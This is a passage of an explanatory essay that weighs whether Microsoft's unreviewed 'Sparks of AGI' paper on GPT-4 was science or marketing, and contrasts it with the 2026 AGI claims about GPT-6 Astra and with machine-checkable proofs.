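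An outside test of Astra also shows how the Microsoft paper could have used a stricter method. For *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI tests, placed the model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it had to work out the rules and the goal for itself. About 500 members of the public had already played the games to provide a human baseline. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that software, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels.

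ARC Prize published both scores and explained the difference. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and had said in advance that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and are much simpler than the real world, so ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

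All this is good evidence that GPT-4 was a step towards much stronger systems, but not that the Microsoft paper's tests showed early AGI in GPT-4. Astra's scores don't show how often GPT-4 would have drawn a good unicorn, or how much GPT-4's training data helped. The later planning results even count against the claim. GPT-4.1, which came after GPT-4, solved none of the problems with random names, and Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did so much better because OpenAI trained it specifically to reason. The ability to solve these problems therefore seems to have come from later work, and not to have been present in GPT-4 when Microsoft's researchers tested it.

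## Do the missing peer review and the company's interest matter?

Peer reviewers try to catch loose definitions and weak tests before a paper comes out. The Sparks paper, by Bubeck and colleagues, seems never to have been peer reviewed. Its entry on Microsoft's website is dated March 2023 but lists no journal or conference. ML Anthology's *Bubeck, Sébastien*, a list of his machine learning publications, does not include it among his papers for 2023 and 2024.

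Bubeck did submit other work to peer review. In his podcast interview with Microsoft Research, he described a small mathematical study of how neural networks learn a very basic element of reasoning, a unit that turns low values to zero. He wrote it with two of his "Sparks" co-authors and others, and it appeared the same year at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Reviewers could follow that study's mathematics, but they would have had much less to check in "Sparks".

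### What reviewers could have changed

Reviewers could have improved the paper without using GPT-4. They could have asked for a title without "artificial general intelligence" in it, or for a definition that GPT-4 might have failed to meet. They could have asked how many times the researchers requested a unicorn and how many of the drawings were recognisable, and insisted that somebody other than the authors mark the answers. Bubeck's team could have met all of these requests while it still had the early version of the model.

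Reviewers could not have searched the training data for the test questions or repeated the experiments on that early version of GPT-4. Marcus called the companies' claims "unreviewed and unreviewable" for this reason. OpenAI and Microsoft had disclosed neither the model's design nor its training data, and he argued that scientists would dismiss an unknown crank who asked for scientific credit on the same terms. He accepted Coca-Cola keeping its formula secret, but would not give it scientific credit for advances that nobody could examine. He objected much more strongly to secrecy about GPT-4 because he thought the model could seriously harm the public. He demanded transparency and wrote that, without it, people should consider shutting the companies' projects down.

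Marcus was sure that reviewers would have rejected the AGI claim, but he was guessing. Conferences publish studies of closed models, and some reviewers might have accepted wording as cautious as "could reasonably be viewed". Even a favourable review would have shown only that a few experts found the argument reasonable, not that GPT-4's abilities were general.

### Criticism after publication

Defenders usually reply that preprints are normal in machine learning, where a model can be out of date before a journal finishes reviewing a paper about it. One of Marcus's readers, whose parents were both research scientists, recalled that in their parents' day papers sometimes came out a year or more after the discovery. A delay like that would have left outsiders without a detailed account of GPT-4 just as millions of people were starting to use it.

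Public criticism also began almost at once. Marcus published his post the day after the paper appeared. On 24 March 2023 Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, called it "a fine marketing paper" with nothing rigorous or academic about it, in a tweet preserved by the recommendation site upcarta. Two weeks later, the hosts of a podcast episode, Goodpods' *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), spent an hour attacking the paper, OpenAI's own document on GPT-4 and the pause letter. Other readers checked details in the kind of discussion a journal's referees might have had in private. One of them called the paper's flawed mathematical proof wrong, others supplied the missing step, and the first reader then settled on "incomplete".

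Critics, unlike referees, cannot hold a paper back until its authors fix it, and many readers never hear of the criticism. The Marketing AI Institute, which teaches marketers about AI, advised its audience to take the paper seriously because it was "a formal research paper from Microsoft". The institute had never before seen a credible source formally publish on the possibility that AGI existed. In the newsletter *The Memo*, lifearchitect (2023) raised its estimate of progress towards AGI from 42% to 48% because of the paper and the release of GPT-4.

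These reactions support another of Marcus's complaints, that the companies presented their work with the graphs, tables and abstracts of a vetted study. Specialists know that a preprint may not have been reviewed. The missing review did more harm among other readers, who could easily assume that independent experts had approved the claim.

### The evidence that the paper was marketing

Microsoft had a large investment in OpenAI and had built GPT-4 into Bing, so it stood to gain if people believed that the model was an early AGI. In the same week, Microsoft Research promoted the paper by releasing the podcast episode in which Bubeck discussed the findings with a colleague. Bubeck cited the new Bing as an example of GPT-4's ability to use tools, which he called "really, really incredible". He went well beyond the research when he said that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman at coding", since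 in his own paper it failed most of the hard programming problems even with five attempts.

Bubeck also gave talks about the work. In announcing one of them, the University of Washington asked whether "artificial INTELLIGENCE has arrived". According to Deccan Herald's reprint of the New York Times report, Microsoft reorganised parts of its research labs to create groups to explore the idea, and chose Bubeck to run one. The authors therefore had their careers to consider as well as a company's product. Bubeck has since moved to OpenAI, as Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck* notes, but that is poor evidence of what he intended in 2023.

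Maarten Sap told the New York Times that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Wired that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims", according to a notice from the university's Siebel School, *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Ringer added that praising a system as highly intelligent encourages people to trust it even when it is deeply flawed. This warning concerns the effect on users, so it would apply even if nobody at Microsoft had planned the paper as an advertisement. A charge that the authors meant to advertise GPT-4 needs evidence of their motive.

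### The draft title

Some critics saw such evidence in a title that the authors had dropped, "First Contact With an AGI System". It was still in the paper's source file as a comment, a line that the typesetting program ignores. lifearchitect reported the title on 24 March 2023 and wrote that Microsoft had chosen to "censor" it.

The dropped title shows that at least one of the authors considered calling GPT-4 an AGI system, without "sparks" or "early". It doesn't show who wrote it, how seriously the others took it or why they changed it. A critic can argue that the team wanted to cause a sensation and then backed down, while a defender can reply that the authors discussed an excessive claim and corrected it, as good researchers should. If publicity had been their only aim, the first title would probably have served them better.

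They also used the phrase "First Contact" openly. Bubeck gave talks under that title, This American Life reports, and Peter Lee used it for a chapter of his book on GPT-4 and medicine. Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe the model's behaviour, and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture the imagination of other researchers. So they picked the title for its effect, though by their account they wanted to impress scientists rather than customers.

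### Were the authors sincere?

The authors' accounts suggest that they believed what they wrote. Lee said that his initial scepticism turned into "frustration, annoyance, maybe even fear". Bubeck told This American Life that he had trouble getting back to sleep after seeing the unicorn.

Ronen Eldan, a mathematician and co-author, expected to catch GPT-4 bluffing. He compared language models to his wife, a psychologist who can talk about any subject for a couple of minutes. When a mathematics professor once described his research to the couple, she replied with a technical term she had picked up from Eldan. It happened to be exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought GPT-4 was doing the same thing and that a longer conversation would expose it. After many days of discussing advanced mathematics with it, he said, he was "running out of ammo", and he gave up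 the argument.

All three gave these accounts after the paper came out, when they had a reason to defend it, but the accounts are detailed and not always convenient for Microsoft. Lee told the programme that he still wasn't willing to say that GPT-4 truly understands. In *First Contact*, the chapter from his book, Peter Lee insists that he is "no hype-monger" and describes "alarmingly absurd blunders" by the model. The chapter also shows how hard it is to separate enthusiasm from promotion. Lee writes that being without GPT-4 can feel like leaving home without a phone, and that both Microsoft and OpenAI had given him the job of finding out what it could do for medicine.

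The Sparks paper describes many failures, which is unusual in an advertisement. In the podcast, Bubeck told listeners to double-check the new Bing's answers and not to rely on it for critical tasks.

Honest researchers can still be wrong, and the conditions at Microsoft made errors harder for them to notice. All 14 authors came to similar conclusions, and secrecy agreements kept them from consulting an outside colleague, who might have asked how often GPT-4 drew the unicorn badly. If the authors were sincere, an independent review would have been even more useful to them.

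Microsoft's investment cannot fully explain the belief that AGI had begun, because people elsewhere shared it. Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay arguing that AGI had already arrived. George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they based this on how language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Google had its own language models to promote, but it had no reason to help Microsoft sell GPT-4.

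### The critics' interests

Booch was an IBM Fellow when he criticised the paper, and IBM competes with Microsoft. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer on IBM's website, Bergmann and Downie (2024) call AGI a "hypothetical" stage of development, and they kept that word when they updated the page in July 2026. There is no evidence that Booch was defending his employer's position, and he had expressed his doubts about AGI before the Sparks paper existed.

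Marcus also had something to sell: he ended the post in which he called the paper a press release with an advertisement for his forthcoming podcast, *Humans versus Machines*. This doesn't affect whether he was right about the undisclosed training data. An interest is a good reason to check what someone says, and anyone could check Marcus's claim, because OpenAI had plainly not released the data. Readers also had a reason to check Microsoft's claim, but they lacked the means to do so.

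### Announcing AGI in 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger claim with less support. He presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by the technology writer Siegler. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

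Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further three days later. In a short post on X, which Fox Business printed in full in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he named the Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train Astra, declared that AGI had arrived, congratulated OpenAI and announced that 400,000 more processors were on the way.

Huang had a great deal to gain from saying that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that his company, Nvidia, had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. He was also replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web rightly adds that none of this makes the claim false.

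The larger problem is that Huang's post gave readers nothing to test. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He did not mention that standard in September. Fox Business attributes another definition to him and Nvidia, which requires an AI to earn top scores in professional exams. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

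Brockman's case is less simple because OpenAI has published definitions of AGI, including "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Information Age notes that he boasted about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But he named no test that Astra had to pass to count as AGI, and the makers of ARC-AGI-3 had already said that a top score would not prove a system was AGI.

The Sparks paper looks better compared with these announcements. Bubeck's team published its definition of intelligence, its tasks and many of the model's failures, so critics could at least identify exactly where the argument was weak.

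### Proofs that outsiders can check

Companies can also publish results that others can check for themselves. In the 2023 podcast, Bubeck imagined that a future model might prove a famous conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. He wondered whether people would be satisfied with a proof that a computer had verified but no human could understand.

In such a language, a person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small checking program then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If one step fails, the program rejects the whole proof. Anyone with the files can run the check again, without access to the AI that wrote them or to its training data. Mathematicians still have to check that the code states the intended problem and adds no extra assumptions, but they can do this by reading the statement and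 the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a result of this kind. OpenAI had at least as much to gain from it as Microsoft had from the Sparks paper, and it announced the proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. But OpenAI's motive doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, so a reader who distrusts everything OpenAI says about its models can still accept the theorem.

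Computer checking would have helped Bubeck's team with only part of its work. It could have exposed the gap in the flawed proof, but no program can check whether a unicorn or a stack of eggs shows general intelligence. Outsiders also can't learn from a verified proof how many attempts a model made, how much help it had or what else it can do. AGI Society similarly argues that since Astra did not find the Navier–Stokes solution itself, the discovery is not evidence of what Astra can do.
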